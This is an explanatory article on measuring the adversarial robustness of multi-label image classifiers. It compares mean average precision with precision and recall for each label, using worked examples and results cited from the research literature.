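# Mean average precision as a measure of multi-label robustness, compared with precision and recall for each label

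## What does a multi-label classifier output, and what can an attack change in it?

Multi-label classification assigns any number of labels to one input. In image recognition, the input is a photograph and the labels name the objects or properties in it. In *Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) contrast this with single-label classification, where the model picks one label for the image's dominant object. They list disease diagnosis and autonomous driving among the uses of multi-label classification. *MCANet* (2025) applies it to drone photographs of hurricane damage.

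Multi-label classifiers are usually evaluated by mean average precision (mAP). Average precision measures how well the model ranks the test images on one label, and mAP is the mean of these scores over all labels. To test robustness, meaning how well a model performs when someone tampers with its inputs, researchers often report mAP on the tampered inputs. Whether this one mean can adequately describe robustness depends on what the model outputs and what an attacker can change in that output for each label.

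### From scores to predictions

If a model with 20 labels is given a photograph of a person walking a dog past a parked bicycle, the correct answer is a list of 20 binary values, with 1 for "person", "dog" and "bicycle" and 0 for the other 17. The network produces a score for each label, and the scores need not add up to one because several labels can be correct at once. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) distinguish the predictor, which produces the scores, from the classifier, which produces the final labels. A rule converts the scores into labels.

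Two rules are common for turning a model's scores into predicted labels. With a threshold rule, the model predicts every label whose score exceeds a fixed value, often 0.5. With a top-k rule, it predicts the k labels with the highest scores, regardless of their values.

Suppose the scores are 0.97 for "person", 0.81 for "dog", 0.46 for "bicycle", 0.30 for "car", and less for everything else. A threshold of 0.5 gives person and dog but misses the bicycle. A top-3 rule gets all three right, but only because the photograph has exactly three labels. On a picture of a dog alone, it has to add two wrong labels, and on a street scene with five labels, it has to leave out two. *Learning Semantic-Specific Graph Representation for Multi-Label Image Recognition* (2019) gives this mismatch between a fixed number of predictions and a varying number of labels as the reason for also reporting results under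 a 0.5 threshold.

The threshold is somewhat arbitrary too. *Query2Label* (2021) warns that precision and recall may change with the threshold. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) avoids choosing one by testing dozens of thresholds between 0 and 0.99999 and plotting the whole curve.

The rule also determines whether an attack counts as successful. If someone alters the photograph so that the "dog" score falls from 0.81 to 0.40, the classifier no longer outputs "dog" under the 0.5 threshold. It still does under the top-3 rule, because only "person" and "bicycle" now score higher.

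### Precision and recall

For one label, say "dog", every test image falls into one of four groups. A true positive is an image with a dog on which the model predicts "dog". A false positive is an image without a dog on which it predicts "dog" anyway, and a false negative is an image with a dog that it misses. The remaining images are true negatives. With TP, FP and FN for the first three counts,

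$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

For the label "dog", precision is the share of "dog" predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of dog images that the model labels "dog". Neither formula includes true negatives. This is useful because most labels are absent from most images, so a model that never predicted any label would still have many true negatives.

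A test set with 80 labels yields 80 precisions and 80 recalls, and papers normally average them. There are two ways of doing so. Let $N_i^c$ be the number of images on which the model correctly predicts label $i$, $N_i^p$ the number on which it predicts label $i$ at all, $N_i^g$ the number that truly carry it, and $C$ the number of labels. The per-class figures, CP for precision and CR for recall, take each label's ratio first and then the mean:

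$$CP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \frac{N_i^c}{N_i^p}, \qquad CR = \frac{1}{C}\sum_i \frac{N_i^c}{N_i^g}.$$

The overall figures, OP and OR, pool the counts of all labels and take one ratio at the end:

$$OP = \frac{\sum_i N_i^c}{\sum_i N_i^p}, \qquad OR = \frac{\sum_i N_i^c}{\sum_i N_i^g}.$$

*Reconstruction Regularized Deep Metric Learning for Multi-label Image Classification* (2020) uses more general names, calling per-class precision and recall (CP and CR) macro-averages and overall precision and recall (OP and OR) micro-averages. Many papers also report CF1, the harmonic mean of CP and CR, and OF1, the harmonic mean of OP and OR.

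The two averages can tell quite different stories about the same model. Here are invented counts for three labels on 1,000 photographs:

| Label | Images with the label | Predictions | Correct predictions | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 500 | 500 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| dog | 100 | 90 | 80 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| bicycle | 20 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

OP is 560/600, or 0.93, and OR is 560/620, or 0.90, but CP is only 0.78 and CR 0.67. "Person" is so common that it outweighs the other labels in the pooled figures. The model misses three in four bicycles, which a reader could not tell from OR alone.

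If an attacker then removes the five remaining correct bicycle predictions but leaves the five wrong ones, OR falls from 0.903 to 0.895 and CR falls from 0.67 to 0.58. The drop in CR is noticeable, but with 80 labels instead of three, the same loss would barely change it. If the attacker also removes the wrong predictions, bicycle precision becomes zero divided by zero, and computing CP requires a convention for labels that the model never predicts.

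### What an attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation is a small or spatially confined change to an input, chosen to make the model err. The budget is the maximum size of the change. Without a budget, the test would be pointless, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a wall.

For changes spread over the whole image, the budget is a bound on a norm of the perturbation $r$, the difference between the attacked and the original image. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025), a single-label study, sets this bound at 0.03, which is about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses one step, 1/255, when training its models. The $L_2$ norm is the square root of the summed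 squares of the changes. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022) reports results for an $L_2$ bound of 0.5.

Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. For example, an $L_2$ change of 0.5 spread evenly over a 448 by 448 colour image, with values from 0 to 1, alters each value by less than 0.001.

A patch attack has a different kind of budget. The attacker may do anything at all to the pixels inside a small region, place that region anywhere, and touch nothing outside it. Jacob and colleagues write the attacked image as

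$$m \circ x + (1-m) \circ x',$$

where $x$ is the original image, $x'$ is arbitrary content, $\circ$ multiplies pixel by pixel, and the mask $m$ (their notation has $r$) is 0 inside the patch and 1 outside. Their main experiments assume a patch of about 2% of the image area. In a 448 by 448 image that is a square some 63 pixels wide, plainly visible to a person. The reason for caring about such an unsubtle attack is that someone can print the patch and stick it on a real object.

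An attacker with full access to the network (a white-box attacker) usually uses gradients to find a perturbation. The attacker chooses the list of labels that the model should wrongly output, measures how far the current scores are from it, and computes which way to change each pixel to reduce that gap. The attacker then changes every pixel by a small step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this step many times and brings the image back within the perturbation budget whenever it exceeds it.

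Repeating the attack step makes a large difference. *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to make ML-GCN, a network that models which labels tend to occur together, output extra labels on photographs from the MS-COCO test set. In the easiest version of the task, where the model had to output at least two labels, a one-step method succeeded on 4.4% of the images, while PGD, with up to 40 steps, succeeded on all of them. A robustness figure measured with a one-step attack is therefore close to worthless on its own, whichever metric it uses.

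### Which labels the attacker goes after

Song and colleagues code each true label $y_i$ as 1 if present and −1 if absent, write $h_i(x)$ for the model's prediction for label $i$, and assume that the model predicts every label of the original image $x$ correctly. They define an untargeted adversarial example as a nearby image $x^*$, with the same true labels, for which $h_i(x^*) \neq y_i$ for at least one label $i$.

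For a targeted example the attacker names two sets of labels that do not overlap: a set $A$ to change and a set $B$ to keep. The task is to find the smallest perturbation $r$ such that

$$h_a(x+r) = -y_a \text{ for every } a \in A, \qquad h_b(x+r) = y_b \text{ for every } b \in B.$$

The predictions for labels in neither set may change or stay the same. For the photograph above, an attacker who wants to remove only the "dog" label from the output sets $A$ to "dog" and $B$ to the other 19 labels.

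Song and colleagues motivate the set $B$ with a spammer who sends advertising images through a recommendation system. The spammer needs the system to classify the image as benign but still label it as scenery, because the scenery label brings it to the intended audience. Preserving the labels in $B$ also makes the attack harder, since the labels share one network and changing one score tends to change others.

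An attack is label-removing if $A$ holds labels that are present, which causes false negatives, and label-adding if $A$ holds labels that are absent, which causes false positives. The literature has names for many more specific aims. The label-removing aims that Liu and colleagues list include hiding one label picked at random, hiding one specific label across many images ("reduction"), and hiding every label. The label-adding aims include forcing one specific label to appear ("augmentation") and their own aim, making the model output as many labels as possible. An "extreme" attack inverts the entire list by removing every label that is present and adding every label that is absent.

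An attack can make one label wrong while all the others stay correct. Song and colleagues trained a network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of photographs with 20 labels, and picked 100 images that showed a person and at least one other labelled thing. Their strongest method removed "person" from the output for all 100 images without changing the other 19 labels. When they tried to add "sheep" to 100 images without sheep, their best method succeeded on 92. These conditions favoured the attacker, who had white-box access and started from images that the model labelled perfectly.

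A third method in the same test stopped once it had moved "person" below the image's other true labels in the ranking. The "person" score was still above 0.5 on 98 of the 100 images, so those attacks failed under the threshold rule.

Liu and colleagues used a PGD-like method with momentum to make ML-GCN output all 80 MS-COCO labels on every image they attacked. The second model they tested never output all 80, though one attack made it output at least 65 on every image. The attacked MS-COCO images had an average of 1.6 true labels, so a typical image had one or two labels that an attack could remove and nearly 80 that it could add.

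### Defences and test sets

Adversarial training generates attacked versions of the training images while the model is learning and trains the model to label them correctly. The attack is typically PGD, with a fixed limit on how much it can change each image. *Class-Level Logit Perturbation* (2022) calls generating these examples the most important step. The method doesn't prove that the resulting model is robust, so a stronger or better-adapted attack may still make it mislabel images.

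A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack of a stated class can push the model's performance on a given input below a certain bound. Jia and colleagues guarantee a minimum number of true labels among the k predicted ones under any $L_2$ perturbation up to a given size, and Jacob and colleagues guarantee a minimum number of true positives under any patch of a given area.

Most of the experiments use the same few collections of photographs. PASCAL VOC has 20 labels, and its 2007 edition has 4,952 test images. MS-COCO has 80 labels, and researchers test on the roughly 40,000 images in its 2014 validation set. NUS-WIDE, a collection of web images with 81 labels, is also common. Other sets have more labels, up to 9,600 for Open Images in the survey by Zhu and colleagues.

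### Partial failure

A single-label model is either right or wrong on each input, so one number, the share of attacked inputs on which it is still right, measures its robustness without losing detail about any individual input. A multi-label model with 20 labels has $2^{20}$ possible outputs for each photograph, a little over a million, and only one is entirely correct. The others range from missing a single bicycle to getting every label wrong, but the untargeted definition above counts them all equally as successful attacks.

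Counting labels instead of images only partly helps. Jacob and colleagues give the example of a photograph, similar to the one here, of a dog, a bicycle and people. Their defence cannot certify any of the three labels when it considers each separately. But "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable to a patch in the bottom left corner and "people" to a patch near the top. One patch cannot be in both places, so at least one label must survive, which gives a certified recall of 1/3. That figure is the same whether the surviving label is "people" or "bicycle", although the difference matters in a car that has to brake for pedestrians.

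## How is mean average precision computed, and what does a given value mean?

Average precision (AP) needs no threshold, because it depends only on how the model orders the test images by their scores for a label. It is simple to compute but harder to interpret, partly because several different figures are called mAP, and partly because an AP of 0.8 can be excellent for one label and worse than guessing for another.

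### Average precision for one label

To compute AP for "dog", sort the test images by their "dog" score, highest first, and go down the list. At every image that really shows a dog, work out the precision so far, which is the share of images from the top of the list down to this one that show a dog. AP is the mean of those precisions. If $P$ images show a dog and they sit at ranks $r_1 < r_2 < \dots < r_P$, then at the $i$-th of them the list so far holds $i$ dogs among $r_i$ images, so

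$$AP = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\frac{i}{r_i}.$$

Take ten test images, four of them with a dog, and a model that places those four at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 7:

| Rank | Dog present? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 6 | no | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 7 | yes | 0.57 | 1.00 |
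| 8 | no | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 9 | no | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| 10 | no | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Only the four "yes" rows enter the mean, which is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.571)/4 = 0.830. The images without dogs at ranks 3, 5 and 6 still lower the mean, because they push the dogs below them further down the ranking. Those at ranks 8 to 10 don't affect it, because no dogs rank below them.

Mistakes near the top of the list lower AP more than mistakes further down. Swapping the images at ranks 3 and 4 moves the third dog up one place and raises AP to 0.893. Swapping those at ranks 6 and 7 also moves a dog up one place, but raises AP only to 0.854. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this holds generally for neighbouring images in the wrong order. The paper contrasts AP with the area under the ROC curve, another common summary of a ranking, which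 equals the share of positive–negative pairs that the model orders correctly. This example has 24 such pairs, so either swap raises that area by 1/24. An attacker can therefore lower AP most by moving images without dogs to the very top.

### Steps, straight lines and coarse grids

Each threshold gives one precision and one recall, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the precision-recall curve. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) defines AP as the integral of precision with respect to recall, which is the area under that curve. A finite test set gives only separate points, so the area depends on how one joins them.

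The formula above joins the points with steps. Each dog raises recall by $1/P$, and the height of the rectangle over that stretch is the precision at the new point. *Inherent Limits on Topology-Based Link Prediction* (2023) describes this as using the precision of whichever point has the higher recall. An alternative is to join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids. On the ten images, starting from a precision of 1 at zero recall, the trapezoids give 0.811, slightly less than the steps.

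The choice between steps and straight lines matters much more when the points are far apart. Suppose an evaluation tries only three thresholds, which cut the list after ranks 2, 7 and 10. The first cut has recall 0.5 and precision 1, and the second has recall 1 and precision 0.571. Steps now give 0.786 and straight lines 0.893, while the same ranking scored 0.830 before. If the first cut falls after rank 3 instead, the two figures are 0.619 and 0.726. This can affect certified evaluations. Jacob and colleagues, for instance, trace their curves from a few dozen thresholds.

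Straight lines are also wrong in principle. To reach a recall between those of the first two cuts, one could apply the stricter threshold to a random half of the images and the looser one to the rest. The stricter cut has two true positives and no false positives, and the looser cut has four true positives and three false positives. The mixture therefore averages three true positives and 1.5 false positives, which gives a precision of 0.667 at a recall of 0.75. The straight line has a precision of 0.786 at that recall, which no such mixture attains. *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves* (Pic, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the curve that the mixtures trace. This curve lies below the straight line, and the area under it here is 0.850. *VUS* (2025), on detecting anomalies in time series, uses steps because straight lines may give too optimistic an estimate.

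In the extreme case, a model gives all ten images the same "dog" score. Its precision-recall curve then has a single point, with recall 1 and precision 0.4, and the step rule gives an AP of 0.4. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the trapezoid rule gives (1 + base rate)/2 in this situation, which is 0.7 here, even though the scores don't separate dogs from other images. Some software breaks ties by the order of the input file. The AP formula would then give the same model 1.0 if the dogs come first in the file and 0.28 if they come last.

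In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) found that one package breaks ties by file order and that ten common tools have various other faults. They ran the ten tools on one set of predictions that split about 836,000 cells into two groups, so nearly all the cells were tied. The tools returned six different areas under the precision-recall curve, from 0.416 to 0.684. The step rule generally gave the lowest values and straight lines the highest. In a contest where 13 teams predicted a complication of pregnancy, one team came first, tenth or last depending on the tool and its settings.

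A neural network with continuous scores produces few ties on ordinary photographs. An attack might produce more by pushing a label's scores on many images so close to 0 or 1 that they round to the same value. Two papers could then report the same clean mAP but different robust mAP (the mAP on attacked inputs) only because their software handles ties differently.

Older results on PASCAL VOC use another rule. For the 2007 competition, the organisers read the curve at eleven recall levels (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1), took the highest precision found at or beyond each level, and averaged the eleven values. The ten-image list scores 0.838 this way. The organisers wanted to smooth out small wiggles in the curve, but Everingham, Eslami and colleagues later acknowledged in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* that the result was too crude to separate methods with low AP. This is a problem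 for robustness work, because a label under a successful attack usually has a low AP.

### The figures called mAP

The APs for the individual labels still have to be combined, though some authors instead combine the scores before computing AP. Here are invented scores for five photographs and three labels, with a tick marking each label that is present.

| Image | person | dog | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
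| 1 | 0.97 ✓ | 0.81 ✓ | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.94 ✓ | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.90 ✓ | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.85 ✓ | 0.08 | 0.25 ✓ |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.70 ✓ | 0.10 |

The columns show that the model ranks every image with a person above every image without one, and does the same for dogs, so both labels have an AP of 1. It ranks the only image with a bicycle third, behind two images without one, so "bicycle" has an AP of 1/3.

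The usual mAP is the unweighted mean over the $C$ labels,

$$mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C} AP_j,$$

which is 0.778 here. Wang, Mizrachi and colleagues (2022), in *MuMIC*, call it macro mAP, and they also report a mean in which each label counts in proportion to its number of positives. With four persons, two dogs and one bicycle, the weighted mean is (4 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1/3)/7, or 0.905.

Micro-averaged AP, which Wang and colleagues call global average precision (GAP), puts all 15 scores on one list, regardless of column, and applies the AP formula once. The six highest scores all belong to labels that are present. The bicycle, at 0.25, comes tenth, behind three absent labels, so the micro-averaged AP is (6 + 7/10)/7 = 0.957.

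Per-image AP ranks the three labels within each photograph, or row, computes AP for that ranking, and averages over photographs. Here every row has a perfect ranking. In image 4, for example, the bicycle's score of 0.25 only has to exceed the absent dog's 0.08. The per-image figure is therefore 1.000, compared with 0.778 by the first method from the same scores, and it does not show the poor ranking of bicycles.

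The figures differ because they weight the labels differently. In the unweighted mean, the single bicycle counts for a third of the total, as much as the four persons together, so when a label has few positives, a single image can dominate. In the weighted mean and the micro-averaged AP, the bicycle is one of seven positives, and the common labels dominate. The per-image figure gives every photograph an equal share, split among its true labels. "Person" then has 60% of the total, "dog" 30% and "bicycle" 10%, and a label that tends to appear alone has more influence than one that appears in crowded scenes.

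The per-image version is common in the evaluation of recommender systems, where users take the place of images and items the place of labels. It usually comes with a cut-off $k$, since nobody scrolls through the whole list. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, count only the relevant items among the first $k$. If a list has $m$ relevant items and the $i$-th of them sits at rank $r_i$, their definition amounts to

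$$AP@k = \Big(\sum_{r_i \le k}\frac{i}{r_i}\Big) \Big/ \min(m,k).$$ The mean over users, or here over images, is mAP@k. Some versions divide by $k$ itself. With $k = 3$, that would give the five perfect rows above an mAP@3 of 0.467 instead of 1, simply because no photograph has three true labels.

The versions can differ more on real data than in the toy table. Wang and colleagues compared three models on travel photographs with 120 labels: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions and not tuned further; ASL, a network trained with a loss designed for rare labels; and their own model, MuMIC. The GAP@10 column pools only the ten highest-scoring labels from each image. All values are percentages.

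| Model | mAP | Weighted mAP | Micro-averaged AP | GAP@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.7 | 56.1 | 32.7 | 44.5 |
| ASL | 60.8 | 68.9 | 67.7 | 77.3 |
| MuMIC | 74.7 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 85.6 |

CLIP trails ASL by 4 points in the first column and by 35 in the third. mAP also depends on which labels are averaged. MuMIC's mAP is 90.1% over the 32 most common labels, 15 points higher than over all 120.

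McDermott and colleagues studied the effect of selecting models by the area under a pooled precision-recall curve. They pooled groups of people instead of labels, but the structure is the same. In one simulation, with 5% positives in one group and 1% in the other, they repeatedly fixed whichever ranking mistake would raise the pooled area most. Most of the fixes were in the 5% group. When they instead chose among random reshufflings of the scores, the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar shares of positives, and clearer where the shares differed a lot. A defence tuned on micro-averaged AP would presumably help common labels most.

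### Only the order of the scores matters

*Algorithmic Foundations of Empirical X-risk Minimization* (2022) writes AP without ranks. With $s_i$ for the score of image $i$ on the label, and $S_+$ for the set of images that carry the label,

$$AP = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i \in S_+}\frac{\#\{j \in S_+ : s_j \ge s_i\}}{\#\{j : s_j \ge s_i\}}.$$

The scores affect AP only through comparisons between two images. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then $g(s_j) \ge g(s_i)$ exactly when $s_j \ge s_i$, so replacing every $s$ by $g(s)$ does not change either count or AP. The AP for "dog" therefore stays the same if one halves all the "dog" scores, subtracts 0.3 from them, or uses the network's raw outputs before it maps them to the range from 0 to 1.

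Multiplying all five "dog" scores in the table above by 0.3 lowers the scores of the two images with dogs to 0.243 and 0.21, but they still rank above every image without a dog. AP for "dog" therefore stays at 1 and mAP at 0.778, although with a threshold of 0.5 the model now misses both dogs. The micro-averaged AP falls from 0.957 to 0.856 because the two correct "dog" labels drop below several absent labels in the pooled list. Per-image AP falls from 1.000 to 0.900 because "dog" now scores lower in image 5 than "person", which is absent from that image.

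Differences in scale between labels may therefore explain much of CLIP's poor pooled result. Wang and colleagues got a probability for each label by having CLIP compare the caption "a photo" with "a photo of" that label, and nothing in this procedure makes a 0.6 for one label equivalent to a 0.6 for another. These differences in scale do not affect mean AP over labels.

Pic and colleagues constructed an example of the same effect with two weather forecasts, A and B, at two places. A is the better forecast at both, with a correlation of 0.85 with the actual weather, compared with 0.80 for B. B's values at the second place are spread twice as widely. When Pic and colleagues pool the counts from the two places by either of two published methods, the precision-recall curves of A and B cross, and B looks better over part of the range purely because of the difference in scale.

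A label's AP stays the same if the same strictly increasing function is applied to that label's scores on all images. An attack that lowers the "dog" score only on images with a dog changes the order, and so does one that lowers it by very different amounts from image to image. The function must be strictly increasing because rounding or clipping creates ties. Per-image AP stays the same under any strictly increasing change to all the scores of one image, even if the change differs between images. Micro-averaged AP stays the same only if the change is the same for every label and every image.

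### Guessing and the worst possible ranking

If the model orders the images at random, a label's AP will be about equal to its prevalence $p$, the share of all test images that carry the label. This is because the share of positives so far will be close to $p$ at any point in a long list. *Match Cutting* (2022) confirms this with a short simulation. With 10,000 items and random scores, the average AP over 1,000 rounds was 0.20 at a prevalence of 0.2 and 0.80 at a prevalence of 0.8.

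In short lists chance does better than that. Manzhos and colleagues derive the exact expectation, which for a complete list of $N$ items with $m$ positives is

$$E[AP] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{m-1}{N-1}N + \frac{N-m}{N-1}H_N\right), \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

For ten images with four dogs, the expected AP under random ordering is 0.53, so the model that scored 0.830 beat guessing by less than a comparison with the prevalence of 0.4 would suggest. The difference between expected AP and prevalence hardly matters in a test set of 4,952 images with 50 positives (0.012 against 0.010), but it matters for per-image AP, where the lists are always short. A photograph with one true label out of 20 has an expected AP of 0.18, although the prevalence is 0.05.

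AP also has a floor above zero. The worst ranking puts every negative image ahead of every positive one, and even then precision recovers a little towards the end of the list as the positives finally arrive. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, worked out how much. At recall $r$, a model on a test set of $n$ images has found $rpn$ positives, and it cannot have more false positives than there are negatives, $(1-p)n$. So its precision is at least $pr/(1-p+pr)$. The area under this lowest possible curve is

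$$AP_{\min} \approx \int_0^1 \frac{pr}{1-p+pr}\,dr = 1 + \frac{1-p}{p}\ln(1-p).$$

For a finite list, the exact minimum average precision is $\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P} \frac{i}{i+N_-}$, where $P$ is the number of positives and $N_-$ is the number of negatives. With four dog images and six others, this formula gives 0.28, while the integral gives 0.23.

Boyd and colleagues propose a rescaled score, $(A - A_{\min})/(1 - A_{\min})$ for an area $A$ with minimum $A_{\min}$, so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1 at any prevalence. The last column applies this to an AP of 0.80:

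| Prevalence | Worst possible AP | AP of a random ranking | An AP of 0.80, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.925 | 0.79 | 0.925 | 0.05 |

A model needs real skill to reach an AP of 0.80 on a label that 1% of the images carry. On a label that 92.5% of the images carry, the same AP is clearly worse than random ordering would give, and close to the lowest possible. Equal AP values on labels of different prevalence therefore do not mean equal skill, but mAP averages them as if they did.

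Boyd and colleagues found a milder version of this in a benchmark built from a film database, where one task has a prevalence near 0.5 and another near 0.05. An area of 0.4 is worse than guessing on the first task and reasonably good on the second. Rescaling lowered one model's mean over the six tasks from 0.733 to 0.680, and its score on the task with prevalence near 0.5 from 0.509 to 0.325. They add that the rescaled score still depends somewhat on prevalence, so it doesn't make labels fully comparable.

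The best entry in the 2007 PASCAL VOC challenge had its highest AP, 0.859, on "person", but random scores give an AP of 0.434 on that label. Everingham and colleagues later corrected for the proportion of positives and concluded that "person" was a harder label than people may have believed.

Prevalence also changes when researchers pick a subset of images to attack. Boyd and colleagues tested one model on the same task at two prevalences, and the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.851 with one positive for every negative and 0.330 with one positive for every 24 negatives. A clean mAP from the full test set and a robust mAP from a selected subset can differ for this reason alone. In an extreme case, Song and colleagues removed "person" from the output on 100 images that all showed a person. The AP for "person" on that set is therefore 1 both before and after the attack, whatever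 the model outputs.

When the images stay the same, a label's AP has the same floor and chance level before and after an attack, so the drop for that label is meaningful. Comparing drops between labels is riskier because the largest possible drop depends on prevalence. If AP starts at 1, a label with a prevalence of 0.01 can lose almost all of it, while one with a prevalence of 0.925 can lose at most 0.21. Boyd and colleagues considered measuring from the chance level instead of the floor, but decided against it partly because scores could then be negative. For attacked inputs, negative scores seem more like an advantage, since they would identify the labels on which an attack has made the model worse than guessing.

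## How much does mean average precision move when one label changes?

mAP is a mean over labels. When an attack changes the APs of some labels, mAP therefore changes by the sum of those changes over the number of labels, $C$:

$$\Delta mAP = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\Delta AP_j.$$

AP lies between 0 and 1, so a change in one label's AP can move mAP over $C$ labels by at most $1/C$. That limit is 5 points (hundredths) for the 20 labels of PASCAL VOC, 1.25 points for the 80 labels of MS-COCO, and about 0.01 points for a set with 9,600 labels, like Open Images.

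### One label among many

Suppose an attack leaves the model unable to tell which images carry a certain label. The label's AP falls from its old value $a$ to roughly the chance level, which is its prevalence $p$, and mAP falls by $(a-p)/C$. For a label that starts at an AP of 0.98, the fall in points is:

| Number of labels | Prevalence 0.5 | Prevalence 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| 80 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

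With 80 labels, robust mAP can fall only from 0.850 to 0.844 when the model loses all ability to recognise a label that half the images carry. A reader who sees only those two scores would probably conclude that the attack had hardly worked.

Other things equal, reducing the most common label to chance lowers mAP the least, even though it affects the most photographs, because that label has the highest chance level. On the 2007 PASCAL VOC test, the chance level for "person" is 0.434, so a drop in its average precision from 0.98 to chance lowers mAP by 2.7 points. For a label that 2% of the images carry, a drop from 0.98 to chance lowers mAP by 4.8 points.

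An attacker can also push a label's AP below chance, towards the lowest value that its prevalence allows. With 80 labels, the falls in the bottom row then become 0.8 and 1.2 points, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Inferring how each label changed from the change in mAP is even harder. If mAP over 80 labels falls by 3 points, the labels' APs have fallen by 2.4 in total. Every label may have lost 0.03, which most users would never notice, or three labels may have lost 0.80 each while the other 77 stayed the same.

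### Gains that offset a loss

No label's AP has improved so far, but gains on some labels can offset a loss on another. With 80 labels, mAP stays the same if one label's AP falls by 0.80 and each of the other 79 rises by about 0.01.

An attacker could keep mAP steady while lowering the "person" score on images that show people by also raising the scores of the other labels that are really present, which tends to raise their APs. If those labels had an average AP of 0.85, they could gain up to 0.15 on average, and a gain of 0.01 would be enough to offset the loss for "person". The attack in *When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) removed "person" from the top three labels of every MS-COCO image it was used on. It lowered mAP@3, which considers only each image's three highest-scoring labels, by 0.13, while three other attacks lowered it by 0.29 to 0.61.

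Offsetting can also happen unintentionally, for instance when researchers compare two defences on the same attacked images. Suppose the second defence's robust mAP is one point higher over 80 labels, so its APs add up to 0.80 more. It could have gained 0.01 on every label, or gained 0.02 on 79 labels and lost 0.78 on the last one. A paper that reported only mAP would present the second defence as better in both cases.

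### One photograph and one label

How far a label's own AP moves depends on how many positives it has and where in the ranking the change occurs. Recall that AP is the mean of $i/r_i$ over the label's $P$ positives, where $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th one. If the $i$-th positive sits at rank $r$ and swaps places with a negative just below it, its term goes from $i/r$ to $i/(r+1)$ and all the other terms stay the same. So AP falls by

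$$\frac{1}{P}\left(\frac{i}{r}-\frac{i}{r+1}\right)=\frac{i}{P\,r\,(r+1)}.$$

A swap at the top of the ranking, where $i$ and $r$ are both 1, lowers AP by $1/(2P)$, which is 0.1 for a label with 5 positives and 0.001 for a label with 500. A swap further down lowers AP by much less. If a model ranks all 500 positives ahead of every negative and the last positive then swaps with the first negative, AP falls by 0.000004.

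An attack usually moves an image much further than one place. The next table shows the AP for "sheep" after an attack, assuming 5,000 test images and a model that ranked them perfectly for that label beforehand. A label-removing attack sends photographs with sheep to the bottom of the ranking, and a label-adding attack sends photographs without sheep to the top.

| Images with sheep | Removed from 1 image | Removed from 5 | Added to 1 image | Added to 5 |
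|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.001 | 0.710 | 0.354 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.769 |
| 500 | 0.998 | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.955 |

When 5 of 5,000 photographs are positives for "sheep", adding the label to five others lowers its AP by 0.646 and mAP over 80 labels by 0.8 points. That is more than the 0.6-point drop in the earlier example, where the model could no longer recognise a label that applied to 2,500 of the 5,000 photographs.

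The table also shows that adding a label can lower AP more than removing one. With 500 positives, in the bottom row, removing the label from five images lowers AP by 0.009, while adding it to five images lowers AP by 0.045, five times as much. When the rest of the ranking is perfect, a real sheep image that loses its label lowers only its own term in the average, whereas a false sheep at the top lowers the precision at every real sheep below it. Adding the label at the very top therefore lowers AP more than removing it from the same number of images, provided that number is small compared with the number of positives. With only 5 positives, removal has the larger effect. Removing the label from five images affects every positive and lowers AP by 0.999, while adding it to five images lowers AP by 0.646.

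Rare labels have unstable APs even without an attack. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of putting any given sheep photograph at the bottom of the list, and otherwise ranks perfectly. On a test set with 5 sheep photographs, it has a 59% chance of misplacing none and a 33% chance of misplacing exactly one. The same model can therefore have an AP of 1.0 on one test set and 0.8 on another. With 500 sheep photographs, its AP would nearly always be about 0.91, give or take 0.01 or so.

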